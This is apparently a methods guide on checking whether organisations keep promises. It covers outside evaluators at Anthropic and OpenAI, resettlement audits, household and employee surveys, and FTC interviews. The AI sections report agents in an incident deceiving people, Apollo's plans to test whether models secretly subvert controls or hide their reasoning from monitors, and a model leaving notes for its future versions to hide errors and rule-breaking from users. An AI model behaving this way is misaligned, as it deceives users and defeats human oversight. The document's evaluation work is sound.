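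This restriction made it hard to find out why the attack happened. A month earlier, METR had proposed that outside investigators answer two sets of questions about serious incidents, as The Decoder reported. One set concerns what happened, including which safeguards were active and whether agents deceived people or worked together. The other concerns causes, such as whether particular training led to the behaviour. METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models and analyse the training data. With that access, the investigators of this attack could, for example, have rerun the main model with different instructions to check whether it still attacked. The records alone allowed them to describe the agents' stated reasons but not to test them this way.

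The investigators stated these limits themselves. They also said that OpenAI had made no other redactions important to their conclusions, except where the report noted them. Their report is strong evidence of what many agents did during one week, but it is not evidence that nothing similar happened in other weeks.

### METR's access to Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees what it called employee-level access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they received company hardware, office space, and access to internal tools and systems broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. They can examine Anthropic's models, safety practices and risk management. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its employees to share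 information with them as they would with colleagues who work on AI alignment.

METR does not need approval to publish, but Anthropic can ask it to remove customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic has two lower levels for evaluators with narrower tasks, and the biosafety non-profit SecureBio is at the lowest.

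Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams of examiners, while "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. Krell has no inside knowledge of the arrangement, but his point about the team's size is hard to dispute. The team can partly make up for its small size by choosing some records at random and publishing a list of the areas it did not examine.

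On 5 November, METR published the results of 11 weeks of work inside Anthropic. The work must have started by about 20 August, well before Anthropic announced the new access, so it is not a clean test of the October terms. It does show what evaluators can do with extensive access.

The report bears directly on a promise that Anthropic has tied to a threshold, the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. In August, the company said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold, and it invited METR to examine the claim.

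METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Part of the evidence was benchmark scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for that figure. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI but called this figure uncertain.

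The scores covered three internal models that were better than any the public had seen. thezvi points out in the newsletter *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could have argued that there had been one jump and no lasting acceleration. Testing the products on sale would not have settled whether the acceleration was lasting.

Cotra, who did not present herself as part of the team, wrote that from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. That is plausible, but the range of 1.3 to 3 includes values below and above the threshold. METR's estimate is also for October, so Anthropic's statement in August may have been right at the time. An evaluator should record that the condition has probably occurred, and then check whether Anthropic has taken the promised security and monitoring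 steps.

Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic redacted most of the argument behind the 80% figure, including the majority of the evidence METR found most convincing. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. METR also used informal staff polls, in which users of the most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. The benchmark scores deserve more weight than these polls, since METR itself had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey.

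### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations in a blog post on 16 November. Each has its own subject:

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it will have access to |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed | Checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour in training and tests, and misalignment monitoring records from that run |
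| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and approved staff |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and approved researchers |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour | What Goodfire calls "deep access" to internal models and systems |

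Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding success. Within the selected run, METR can set its own priorities and choose its own experiments. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, which quotes the post at length, reports that OpenAI and METR had also preliminarily agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but had not settled its scope.

Transluce's work could be particularly useful for checking promises, because a company that tests its models badly is less likely to discover that it has to act. But Transluce's first assignment lasts only six weeks, and it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce and OpenAI plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, partly on how test results influence decisions to release models.

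Goodfire's role is closer to consultancy than to inspection. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Goodfire's work could make the models safer, but an evaluator should not count it as an independent check on whether OpenAI keeps its promises.

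OpenAI linked the programme to its commitment under the White House Accord to have outsiders assess its safety controls. METR's planned assessment of monitoring would fit that commitment well, but OpenAI still has to agree to it. thezvi also notes that none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For someone compiling a commitment register, this is the largest gap in the programme, because the assessors may find evidence about particular promises but nobody is assigned to check every promise.

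### How Apollo will test specific claims

Apollo's assignment comes closest to the method of a commitment register, because it starts with specific statements that evidence could confirm or refute. Six Apollo employees will spend four months assessing four claims about "subversion", by which they mean a model secretly working against its developers' intentions or controls. Taken literally, the claims require the following evidence:

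| Claim | Evidence that would refute it | What could still be wrong if Apollo finds no such evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | Training records in which the model earned rewards for getting around a control | Other training runs may have rewarded it |
| Strong tests and attacks do not elicit subversion | A case that others can reproduce | The model may have recognised the tests, or a stronger attack might succeed |
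| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | One confirmed attempt | The attempt may be missing from the records or from the part that Apollo read |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Subversion that left no sign in the model's reasoning | The model may hide its reasoning in other situations |

One good counterexample can refute any of these claims, but confirming them is much harder. The claim about internal use, for example, covers everything the models did in the agreed period, much like a developer's promise never to fell trees in the nesting season. It also depends on the claim about detection, because if a model could subvert its controls without leaving signs in its reasoning, clean records would be weak evidence that it had never tried. Apollo could test detection by creating models that subvert their controls in known ways and checking how many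 cases the monitors catch.

The result of an assessment could depend on which model and period it covers. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI had already published evidence that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and rule-breaking from users. An assessment of that model would have to explain what the training had rewarded, while one that left the model out could reach a more favourable conclusion without contradicting any evidence.

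Apollo will be able to see relevant code and datasets, and the results of reinforcement learning runs, including the rewards and any available reasoning. It will also be able to query intermediate checkpoints directly. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, risks security or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

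Apollo plans one report on training and another on the remaining claims. Each will describe Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess. If OpenAI asks for redactions, Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions. These rules would let readers tell which claims Apollo confirmed and which it lacked the evidence to judge. A single overall verdict such as "no serious problems found" would obscure that difference.

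Apollo did not say when the work would begin. If it started with the announcement, it would end in mid-March 2027.

### Checking Altman's pledge of "employee-like access"

On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. He said the evaluators would have "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The pledge belongs in the register because an identifiable person made it on behalf of a company.

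OpenAI's commitment on embedded evaluators is best split into two entries, one for bringing them in and one for their access. The first is easy to check. OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations by 16 November, and the entry can be marked "delivered" once they are at work inside the company. The second is harder to check because employees do not all have the same access. An engineer who trains models can see far more than someone in the press office.

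METR's October 2026 proposal for assessing unreleased models offers a reasonable test of Altman's pledge. It called for a broad survey of misalignment to establish the worst that a developer's agents might plausibly do. Mother Jones reports that evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". That would include training code and the tools for running simulations. METR wrote the proposal after Altman made his pledge, and OpenAI never agreed to define the pledge that way. But the proposal is close to the ordinary meaning of his words, and Anthropic's terms for METR show that a company can offer something similar.

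| | OpenAI's November terms | METR's terms at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on the assessment | Tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams |
| Subject | A separate, agreed scope for each assessor | Models, safety practices and risk management |
| Contact with staff | Mainly employees OpenAI has approved | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues |

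OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment was "less expansive" than its October proposal. Its post did not mention Altman's pledge, thezvi observes.

Critics argue that OpenAI has retreated from the pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could use Slack, where employees discuss their work. Slack is a good source for checking promises because people write messages as events happen, usually without an evaluator in mind.

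Tomek Korbak, formerly OpenAI's technical contact for two of the Hugging Face investigators, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another former employee, Mikita Balesni, said he had seen outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman had publicly promised it. OpenAI had dismissed both men, so they may hold a grudge, but they also had direct knowledge of its work with outsiders. Mother Jones, which reached a similar conclusion, disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

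OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they mattered most for assessing key safety claims.

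This reply has some merit. METR may well find checkpoints and training records, which most employees probably cannot see, more useful than a general employee login. Nathan Calvin, who called METR's assignment extremely narrow, still considered the four collaborations reasonable. But defending the programme as a good start does not address whether it provided the particular kind of access Altman promised. An employee studying misalignment would not normally need the company's permission to talk to a colleague or to look beyond one training run.

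On this evidence, the entry for employee-like access should read "not delivered as of 16 November 2026". Altman appears to have set no deadline, so OpenAI could still keep the promise by widening the terms in a later phase. The entry should therefore include a date for rechecking it, and the follow-on work with Transluce planned for early 2027 would be a natural time.

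## Evidence from surveys of the people affected

The people a promise was meant to benefit are sometimes the best source on whether it was kept. If a mining company's records show that it compensated every family it moved, the families can say whether the money arrived and whether it was enough to buy a similar house. An evaluator can survey them and calculate the share who received what they were promised.

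Surveys of whether promises were kept have been used most for resettlement. When a mine, dam or railway displaces households, the developer usually promises them land, housing, compensation and help to restore their income. It writes these promises into a resettlement action plan, which can serve as a commitment register.

### What a resettlement completion audit requires

The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private-sector arm, has a rule called Performance Standard 5 for clients whose projects displace people. Its guidance on checking the results, IFC's *Module 7 Monitoring*, describes a completion audit by resettlement specialists who have had no previous part in the project. The auditors have to find out whether:

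- the developer delivered everything in the plan, promptly and fairly
- compensation covered the full cost of replacing what people lost, and people used it for that
- households have at least regained their earlier living standards and livelihoods
- the developer has resolved complaints and court cases, or made provision for resolving them soon.

If the answer to any of these is no, the auditors recommend corrective measures.

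Livelihoods are usually the hardest part, so IFC tells auditors to concentrate on them. The auditors compare each household's economic situation with a baseline survey from before the move, ideally using the same questions. If there are too many households to visit, they draw a representative sample using the baseline survey's method. They can also compare the displaced households with similar ones unaffected by the project. They hold group discussions to learn what the questionnaire missed.

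IFC expects the audit one to five years after people move. New farmland may take three to six seasons to reach normal yields, and the auditors should wait until the developer has stopped supplying fertiliser or seed, because a harvest that depends on free fertiliser doesn't show that a family can support itself. *Compliance reviews and close out audits*, from the mining company Anglo American, calls for an audit within three years of relocation. Families are easier to find with an earlier audit, but where there is one harvest a year, three years could be too early to judge the slowest farms.

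IFC accepts that restoring every household's livelihood will usually be impossible, so the plan should set a target, such as 90%. The target should also apply to each subgroup. Suppose 900 of 1,000 households have recovered, but only 30 of the 100 headed by women. The developer has met the target overall but failed most of the households headed by women.

IDB Invest, which lends to companies in Latin America and the Caribbean, requires auditors to check whether the developer kept the promises in its plan and whether it complied with Performance Standard 5. A developer could keep every promise in a weak plan and still fail to meet the standard.

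Some critics think the standard itself is inadequate. Bank Information Center's *Reforming IFC Performance Standard 5 on Land Acquisition and Involuntary Resettlement* (2026), a joint submission by campaign groups, argues that displaced people still suffer lost livelihoods, poorer health and food insecurity. Accountability Console's *IFC's Safeguard for Forced Displacement Needs a Makeover* objects to audit language about whether people had the opportunity to restore their own livelihoods, because it shifts responsibility onto them. An auditor can avoid this problem by recording both how many households the developer offered training and how many regained their income. If 95% got the offer and 50% recovered, the developer kept a promise to offer training but not a promise to restore livelihoods.

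### Household surveys in Ghana and Cambodia

Newmont's Ahafo South gold mine in Ghana affected about 8,000 households, 685 of which had to move. IFC uses the project as an example of good monitoring. The company had its own monitoring unit, and two outside consultants reviewed the resettlement twice a year and later annually. Three years after the resettlement was complete, surveyors questioned households, and an audit report drew on the results. The outside reviewers' reports were public, but the company's internal reports were not.

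People near the mine have disputed how well Newmont treated them. Sierra Club's *Women in Ghana Battle a U.S.-Owned Gold Mine for Land and Livelihood* describes a farmer named Konadu who lost land that had given her a steady income and served as collateral for loans. She now farms in another community on land that someone lets her use for free. The article contrasts her account with Newmont's statement that it "restores the livelihoods of those impacted". Taken literally, that statement would be refuted by one confirmed failure, though one failure would not show that the company had missed a target of, for example, 90%.

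A survey can also miss a small group. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ghana* (2020) carries a report that Newmont had promised to rehouse some 25 households in another part of the Ahafo mining area within six months, but had not finished the houses almost two years later, despite a court order. If 25 of 8,000 households were affected in this way, a random sample of 100 would have a 73% chance of including none of them. Auditors would find them much faster by reading complaints and court records, which is a good reason for IFC's requirement to check both.

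A report published by Inclusive Development International (2020) describes a survey in Cambodia of households that had lived beside a railway. The surveyors planned to compare those who had moved to a resettlement site at Trapeang Anhchanh with those still living along the tracks. They soon found that many relocated households did not regularly live at the site, so they added these as a third group. If they had questioned only the people they found at home, they would have missed the households for whom the site had probably worked worst.

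The surveyors collected information about conditions before and after the move. They found no significant differences in the demographics of the three groups and concluded that comparing the groups' outcomes was fair. This finding reasonably supports the comparison but doesn't prove that the groups started out alike, because two families of the same size and age may have had very different savings or debts.

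In Cambodia, the Asian Development Bank began auditing the resettlement for its Highway One project in November 2004. According to *Resettlement Audit and Unsolved Problems*, by the campaign group Mekong Watch, this audit also confirmed most of the problems that Cambodian organisations had reported three years earlier. The bank admitted that it should not have approved the government's resettlement programme, and recommended that the government pay eligible families the compensation they were owed.

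Another audit examined the bank's efforts to make amends in Cambodia. Phnom Penh Post's *ADB's efforts to make good off to shaky start, audit finds* allows a rough comparison by promise:

| Promise | What the audit found |
|---|---|
| Compensation for lost property and income | Valuation errors in a sizeable percentage of cases, many of which the bank's programme had since corrected |
| Adequate infrastructure at the new sites | An incomplete list of what was substandard, after too little consultation |
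| Living standards at least as good as without the project | An exit strategy that seemed to ignore other ways of achieving this |

The first row shows why a survey should ask for the date and amount of each payment. A family that received too little in one year and the rest three years later could truthfully answer either yes or no to "Did you get the right amount?"

### When 400 households do not answer

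Surveyors rarely reach everyone. IFC warns that some households are impossible to trace, especially if they have left the resettlement site. Others are not home, refuse to take part, or no longer include anyone who remembers the move.

Suppose a developer promised compensation to 1,000 households. An evaluator tries to contact them all, 600 answer, and 80% of those say they received it. That makes 480 households with compensation, 120 without and 400 unknown. The true share of households that received compensation is therefore between 48%, if none of the 400 did, and 88%, if all of them did.

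More generally, if a share r of households answers and a share p of those received compensation, the true share must lie between:

r × p and r × p + (1 − r)

The gap between these bounds is 1 − r, the share of households that did not answer. If the evaluator surveyed 10,000 households and got the same response rate, the range would still be 48% to 88%. The usual margin of error for 600 answers would be about 3 percentage points, but it covers only random sampling error and holds only if the households that did not answer resemble those that did.

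The families who left may well differ from those surveyed. They may have left because they never received their money, or because they received it promptly and bought a house elsewhere. An evaluator who reports 80% is assuming that the families who left were paid at the same rate as those surveyed.

Even a wide range can sometimes show whether a promise was kept. If the developer promised to compensate at least 90% of households, it broke the promise, because the highest possible figure is 88%. If it promised 75%, we can't tell from the survey whether it kept the promise.

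The evaluator can best narrow the range by choosing a small random sample of the missing households and searching hard for them. If the evaluator traces 50 of the 400 and finds that 25 received compensation, the best estimate for all 400 is 200. Adding the 480 gives 680 out of 1,000, or 68%, with a margin of about 5 percentage points. The evaluator learns more from those 50 interviews than from another 500 with people who are easy to find, but only by tracing nearly every household in the sample, because those that are easiest to trace may differ from the rest in whether they received compensation.

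### Errors in the answers people give

If nobody surveyed households before the move, the evaluator does not know what income the developer had to restore. Even with a baseline, the comparison often covers three to six years, during which the economy changes. If a displaced household's monthly income rose from $100 before the move to $120 afterwards while prices rose by 30%, its income now buys about 8% less. If similar families nearby went from $100 to $140, the displaced household's income has also grown less than theirs. This is why IFC sees benefits in using a comparison group as well as a baseline.

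An evaluator without a baseline may ask people to recall their earlier income, but few can remember what they earned in an ordinary month five years ago. People who are unhappy now may also remember the past as better than it was. Recall is more likely to be right about large, concrete things, such as how many cows a family owned or whether their house had a tin roof. Old photographs, land records and satellite images can confirm some of these answers.

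Families that hope for more compensation also have a reason to understate what they received. Their hope is reasonable, since the Highway One audit led the bank to recommend payments. Families that fear the company or local officials may say that everything is fine. IFC notes that people are reluctant to reveal their real earnings, and advises evaluators to ask about spending, possessions and debts too, and to include the same questions in the baseline. Evaluators should tell respondents truthfully whether their answers could affect compensation, and keep the answers confidential so that nobody can punish them for complaining.

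Finally, a survey may measure whether people are satisfied instead of whether they received what they were promised. A family can be satisfied with a smaller house than it was promised, or dissatisfied with one that matches the promise. Satisfaction is worth measuring, and IFC recommends doing so a year after the move, but it should be recorded separately from delivery.

| Promise | Question that tests it | Question that does not | Evidence to compare |
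|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | "How much did you receive, and on what dates?" | "Was the compensation fair?" | Receipts or bank records |
| Replacement land | "How much land did you receive, and who farms it now?" | "Are you happy with your land?" | Title deed and a site visit |
| Housing | "Who lives in the house, and does the tap work?" | "Do you like your new home?" | Inspection |
| Restored income | "What did you spend last month, and what do you own and owe?" | "Is life better now?" | The same answers in the baseline survey |

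### What Indonesian villagers could and could not see

Evaluators sometimes ask residents to judge work that the residents had no good way of observing. Olken (2009), in *Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality*, measured how accurate such judgements were in 477 villages on the Indonesian island of Java that were building roads of rock, sand and gravel with public money. Village committees bought the materials and hired the workers, so they could steal by reporting inflated prices or quantities.

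Surveyors asked 3,691 adults how likely it was that someone had diverted money from the road project, with five possible answers from "none" to "very high". Separately, engineers and surveyors measured the finished roads and local prices to estimate each road's actual cost. On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing.

Villagers' suspicions rose only slightly with the amount missing. If missing spending rose by a tenth, from 24% to 26.4%, the share of villagers who suspected corruption would rise from 36% to about 36.3%. If the same relationship held for larger increases, doubling the missing money would raise the share only to about 39%. The 36% includes the 8.9% of villagers who gave no answer. Olken counted them as suspicious rather than discarding them because, in interviews, many seemed uncomfortable saying that there was corruption.

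Errors in the engineers' measurements might have made the relationship look weak. To check this, Olken split the measurements for each road into two random halves and used one half to correct for errors in the other. The correction made the estimated relationship only about a sixth stronger, so measurement error explains little of the weakness.

A better explanation is that villagers noticed some kinds of theft and not others. Their suspicions rose clearly when officials had inflated prices, but hardly at all when officials had inflated quantities. People know what a truckload of sand costs, but even an engineer struggles to tell how much sand is in a road without measuring it. Nearly all the missing money came from inflated quantities, and reported prices were on average about right. Olken suggests that officials may have deliberately hidden theft where villagers were least likely to notice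 it.

Answers also depended on who was answering. Among people in the same village, who were asked about the same road, men and better-educated people reported more corruption, while relatives of the project's head reported less. In proportional terms, education affected the answers more than twice as much as the missing money did. If a survey happened to reach better-educated people in one village than in another, it could make the first village's road look more corrupt when it was not.

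These errors did not always cancel out across a village. In ethnically mixed villages, people suspected more corruption but engineers found less money missing. Olken thinks villagers who trusted each other less may have watched the project more closely. An experiment in the same villages tested ways of reducing corruption, and he found that relying on perceptions instead of measurements would have led to quite different conclusions about the results.

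He used two techniques that would help in other surveys. First, he asked the same question about the President of Indonesia. Because everyone was judging the same person, the answers showed which people tended to suspect corruption everywhere, and adjusting for this tendency strengthened the link between suspicion and missing money. Second, he tested whether people changed their answers depending on how he would use them. He told a random half of 630 respondents that a summary would be read out at a village meeting, and reminded the others only that their answers were confidential. Average reported corruption did not differ significantly between the two groups. This suggests, but does not prove, that people were reporting what they believed.

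Residents can still be reliable sources on what they know at first hand. Olken, for example, relied on workers to report their own wages and hours. An evaluator can ask villagers whether the road reaches the fields or what they earned building it, but should send an engineer to measure the gravel's thickness.

### What users of AI products could report

Users of an AI product are in much the same position as the villagers. They can report whether they received a notice, found a setting or got a reply to a complaint. But they can't see a company's internal safeguards, so asking whether they think the product is safe would mostly measure its reputation.

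Suppose a company promises to notify users when a safety filter blocks a request, let them keep their conversations out of training, and answer complaints within 14 days. An evaluator can open an account to confirm that the notice and setting exist. A survey can show whether ordinary people notice them and can use them. If the setting exists but only 5% of users who looked for it found it, the company may have technically kept its promise without giving users much control.

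People also claim to have seen things that they have not. The evaluator can measure this by asking survey respondents about a notice that never existed. If 40% say they remember the real notice and 15% say they remember the invented one, many of the 40% are probably guessing too.

The promise about complaints needs a different sample. If 2% of 3,000 surveyed users have complained, only 60 can say whether they got an answer in time, which gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points near 50%. Sampling from the company's list of complaints would be better, as IFC reviewers do when they interview people who have filed grievances. But the company controls that list, and it leaves out anyone who never managed to submit a complaint. Just as the families who left the resettlement site were hard to reach, a survey of current users would miss people whose accounts the company has closed,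 who may have needed the complaint route most.

### Asking employees about reporting channels

Employees can check some promises that users cannot. According to a campaigner's reply under *Call on AI Companies Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*, AI companies say that staff can report safety concerns internally without retaliation. An outsider can read the policy if the company publishes it, but only staff can say whether they know about the reporting channel and would dare to use it.

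Surveys need to ask separately whether employees know where to send a report and whether they trust the people who receive it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI's whistleblowing channel runs through its legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf, so an employee might know about the channel and still not trust the people running it.

In 2026, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who report wrongdoing at AI companies, was running the most relevant survey. AIWI designed it with Coventry University and opened it to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey has a five-minute core and an optional ten-minute extension. It covers what concerns employees might raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies assess concerns, and which reporting channels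 exist. The invitation doesn't include a sample size or results, but AIWI plans to publish a report.

Respondents stay anonymous and can skip any question, including the one asking for their employer's name, which makes it safer to answer honestly. To keep out impostors, AIWI uses targeted recruitment, looks for inconsistent answers, and asks about details that only someone inside these companies would know. Volunteers may still differ from their colleagues. People with a grievance may be more eager to respond, and the most frightened may avoid even an anonymous survey.

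AIWI designed the survey to inform its own strategy and research on the industry, not to verify any company's safety commitments. It will not compare or rank companies, and because respondents need not name their employer, the results may not support a verdict on any one company. AIWI separately rates companies' whistleblowing policies, but only on how open the companies are about them, not on whether the channels work. The staff surveys at Anthropic described earlier were about how AI affected productivity. Nobody appears to have published a survey in 2025 or 2026 designed to check whether an AI company had kept a safety commitment.

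Such a survey would be fairly easy to design. The evaluator could ask employees to name the channel for reporting safety concerns, then compare their answers with the policy. This is better than asking whether they know how to report a concern, since people may say yes out of embarrassment. Further questions could cover whether they would use the channel, whether they ever have, and what happened. Following IFC's rule on subgroups, the evaluator should report results for contractors and safety researchers separately, unless a group is so small that its answers would identify someone.

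Getting enough replies would be harder. If a company has 1,000 employees, 150 respond and 90 of them name the right channel, the rate among respondents is 60%, but the share among all employees could be anywhere from 9% to 94%. An outside organisation could try to raise the response rate without exposing anyone by sending each employee a single-use link and keeping the list of names apart from the answers. It would then know how many people had replied, and nobody could respond twice.

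The evaluator would also want to know what happened to employees' reports. Resettlement projects track how many complaints are open and how long each takes to resolve. None of the major AI companies published comparable figures for their whistleblowing systems when *Call on AI Companies Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies* appeared. A company could release yearly totals without revealing who had complained, and an evaluator could compare those totals with the number of employees who say they filed a report.

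## Evidence from interviews with affected people and staff

A survey can show that 30% of displaced households never received their land, but it usually can't show why. The people involved may know that the developer bought the wrong plots, or that an official held back the title deeds. An evaluator who interviews a few of them at length can learn how a promise failed, what the records leave out and where to look next.

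Interviews are much weaker evidence of how often something happened. If eight of ten interviewees never received a title deed, the evaluator can't conclude that 80% of households never received one, because the evaluator probably picked those ten for what they might know. But if one of them mentions a cabinet of unsigned deeds at the district office, the evaluator can go and count the deeds.

### Whom to ask and how

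For each doubtful entry in the commitment register, the evaluator should interview someone who did the work, someone who checked it and someone the promise was meant to help. The organisation will often suggest interviewees. They can be useful but are unlikely to be the people with the most to complain about, so the evaluator should also find others through old staff lists, complaint files and court records. Former employees have less to lose by talking, but some hold a grudge and none saw what happened after they left.

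Evaluators often stop interviewing once several interviews in a row have added nothing new. This can mislead them if everyone they spoke to worked in the same team, so the last few interviewees should come from outside that team.

Good interviews begin with broad questions. "What happened after the alarm went off?" lets people bring up things the evaluator had not thought of, whereas "Did you respond promptly?" mostly invites a yes. The evaluator can then ask for the date, who else was present and whether anyone wrote it down. The evaluator also needs to know whether interviewees saw the event or heard about it, because five people may describe the same failure when four of them only heard about it from the fifth.

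Notes can introduce errors too. METR criticised a staff survey of 16 people in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that one respondent never directly gave the answer that Anthropic counted. An interviewer can prevent this by reading the main points back at the end and asking the person to correct them.

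Before the interview, the evaluator should explain who will see the notes and which details might still identify the interviewee. Leaving out a name does little to protect someone if only three people could have known the fact they reported. Interviewing more people than necessary, away from the workplace, makes it harder for managers to work out who said what. The evaluator should also contact interviewees a few months later to ask whether anyone has punished them for taking part.

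When a claim comes from only one interview, the evaluator should look for a second source. If an engineer says that a monitor was off for the first week of May, the evaluator can check the logs for that week or ask someone who was on duty and has not spoken to the engineer. The entry should stay at "cannot be verified" until one of these sources confirms the claim.

### The FTC's study of merger remedies

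The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, relied mainly on interviews for a large check on promises made by merging companies. When two rivals want to merge, the FTC sometimes allows it if they promise to sell part of their business to another company (a divestiture), and it writes that promise into a binding order. The FTC can easily confirm that the sale took place, but it is much harder to find out whether the buyer went on to compete as hard as the company that disappeared in the merger.

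According to the FTC (2017), its staff examined 89 orders from 2006 to 2012, which affected 400 markets and involved 121 buyers. They used a different method for each of three groups:

| Orders | Number | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supermarkets, funeral homes, clinics and similar businesses | 15 | Questionnaires |
| Pharmaceutical companies | 24 | Existing records, including reports by the monitors who oversaw the sales |
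| All other industries | 50 | Interviews and sales figures |

For the 50 orders in the last row, FTC staff interviewed nearly 200 businesses and collected sales figures from almost as many. When the study began, the FTC said staff planned to speak to the buyers, the merged company, its other significant competitors and customers. A buyer may blame the seller for its own mistakes, while the merged company would like the FTC to think that the sale went well. Customers have less reason to take sides, but may know little about the sale.

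The study's final report called a remedy a success if competition stayed at its pre-merger level or returned to it within two to three years. It called the remedy a "qualified success" if competition took longer to recover, and a failure if competition never recovered.

By this standard, more than 80% of the 50 orders maintained or restored competition. Every sale of an ongoing business succeeded. In ordinary mergers between rivals, about 70% of the remedies succeeded when companies sold only selected assets, such as a factory or a set of brands.

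The interviews help explain this gap. Some buyers said that the package left out things they needed, that they had too little time to examine it, or that they had trouble taking over back-office work such as billing. Someone who buys an ongoing business gets its staff, suppliers and customers along with the machinery, while a buyer of selected assets has to find some of these elsewhere. An evaluator with only the sales figures could have seen that a buyer was struggling, but not that it was sending invoices late.

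### Criticisms of the FTC's method

Much of the criticism came before the interviews. The American Antitrust Institute (2015), which campaigns for stricter competition enforcement, objected that the FTC planned to interview only firms still in the market. If three of a market's ten competitors closed after a merger and the other seven all said competition was healthy, the FTC would have a unanimous result without hearing from the three firms most likely to disagree. The institute also warned that surviving firms might fear retaliation by the merged company, so it considered a lack of complaints poor evidence that remedies had worked.

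Memory was another problem. The FTC left out orders from 1995 to 2005, partly because people might have forgotten the details. The American Antitrust Institute replied that this excluded close to 200 orders, almost 70% of those since the FTC's previous study, and that sales figures do not depend on anyone's memory. It also doubted that interviewees would remember the oldest orders the FTC did include. Both objections are reasonable. The FTC could have addressed both by using records for the older orders and interviewing people only about the newer ones.

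The FTC planned to collect sales figures for the year of each remedy and the three years on either side. A buyer's sales can recover while its products get worse or it gives up on research, so the institute also wanted evidence on quality, reliability and research, and another review after about six years. It had also complained that the FTC's proposal gave no clear test of success. The final report provided one, but staff still had to judge what competition would have looked like without the merger, which no interviewee could know.

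The FTC was also assessing its own orders. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, later urged his colleagues to consider releasing more information about the study, having it reviewed independently, or withdrawing it. In *Revisiting Structural Remedies*, the economist John Kwoka finds weak methods and inconsistent definitions of success in several widely cited studies of divestitures, and considers the record of divestitures more mixed than many advocates claim. Kwoka sat on the American Antitrust Institute's board, so an evaluator should not treat him and the institute as entirely separate critics.

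The comparison between ongoing businesses and selected assets is more trustworthy than the 80% figure. Leaving out failed competitors probably made both kinds of sale look better than they were, but there is no obvious reason it would have created the whole gap between them.

### Coached workers and interviews on the premises

Retailers often promise that their suppliers treat workers decently, and send auditors to factories to check. The auditors usually interview some of the workers, but the factory's managers know about the visit in advance and could lose a contract if the audit goes badly.

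*Looking for a Quick Fix*, a 2005 report by the Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of unions and campaign groups, draws on interviews with 670 workers at 40 factories in eight countries. It describes managers who coached workers on what to tell auditors, and auditors who questioned workers inside the factory, where the workers did not feel free to speak. The report is good evidence that coaching happened in several countries, but it doesn't show how common coaching was, since the campaign was looking for problems, or how much it changed the workers' answers.

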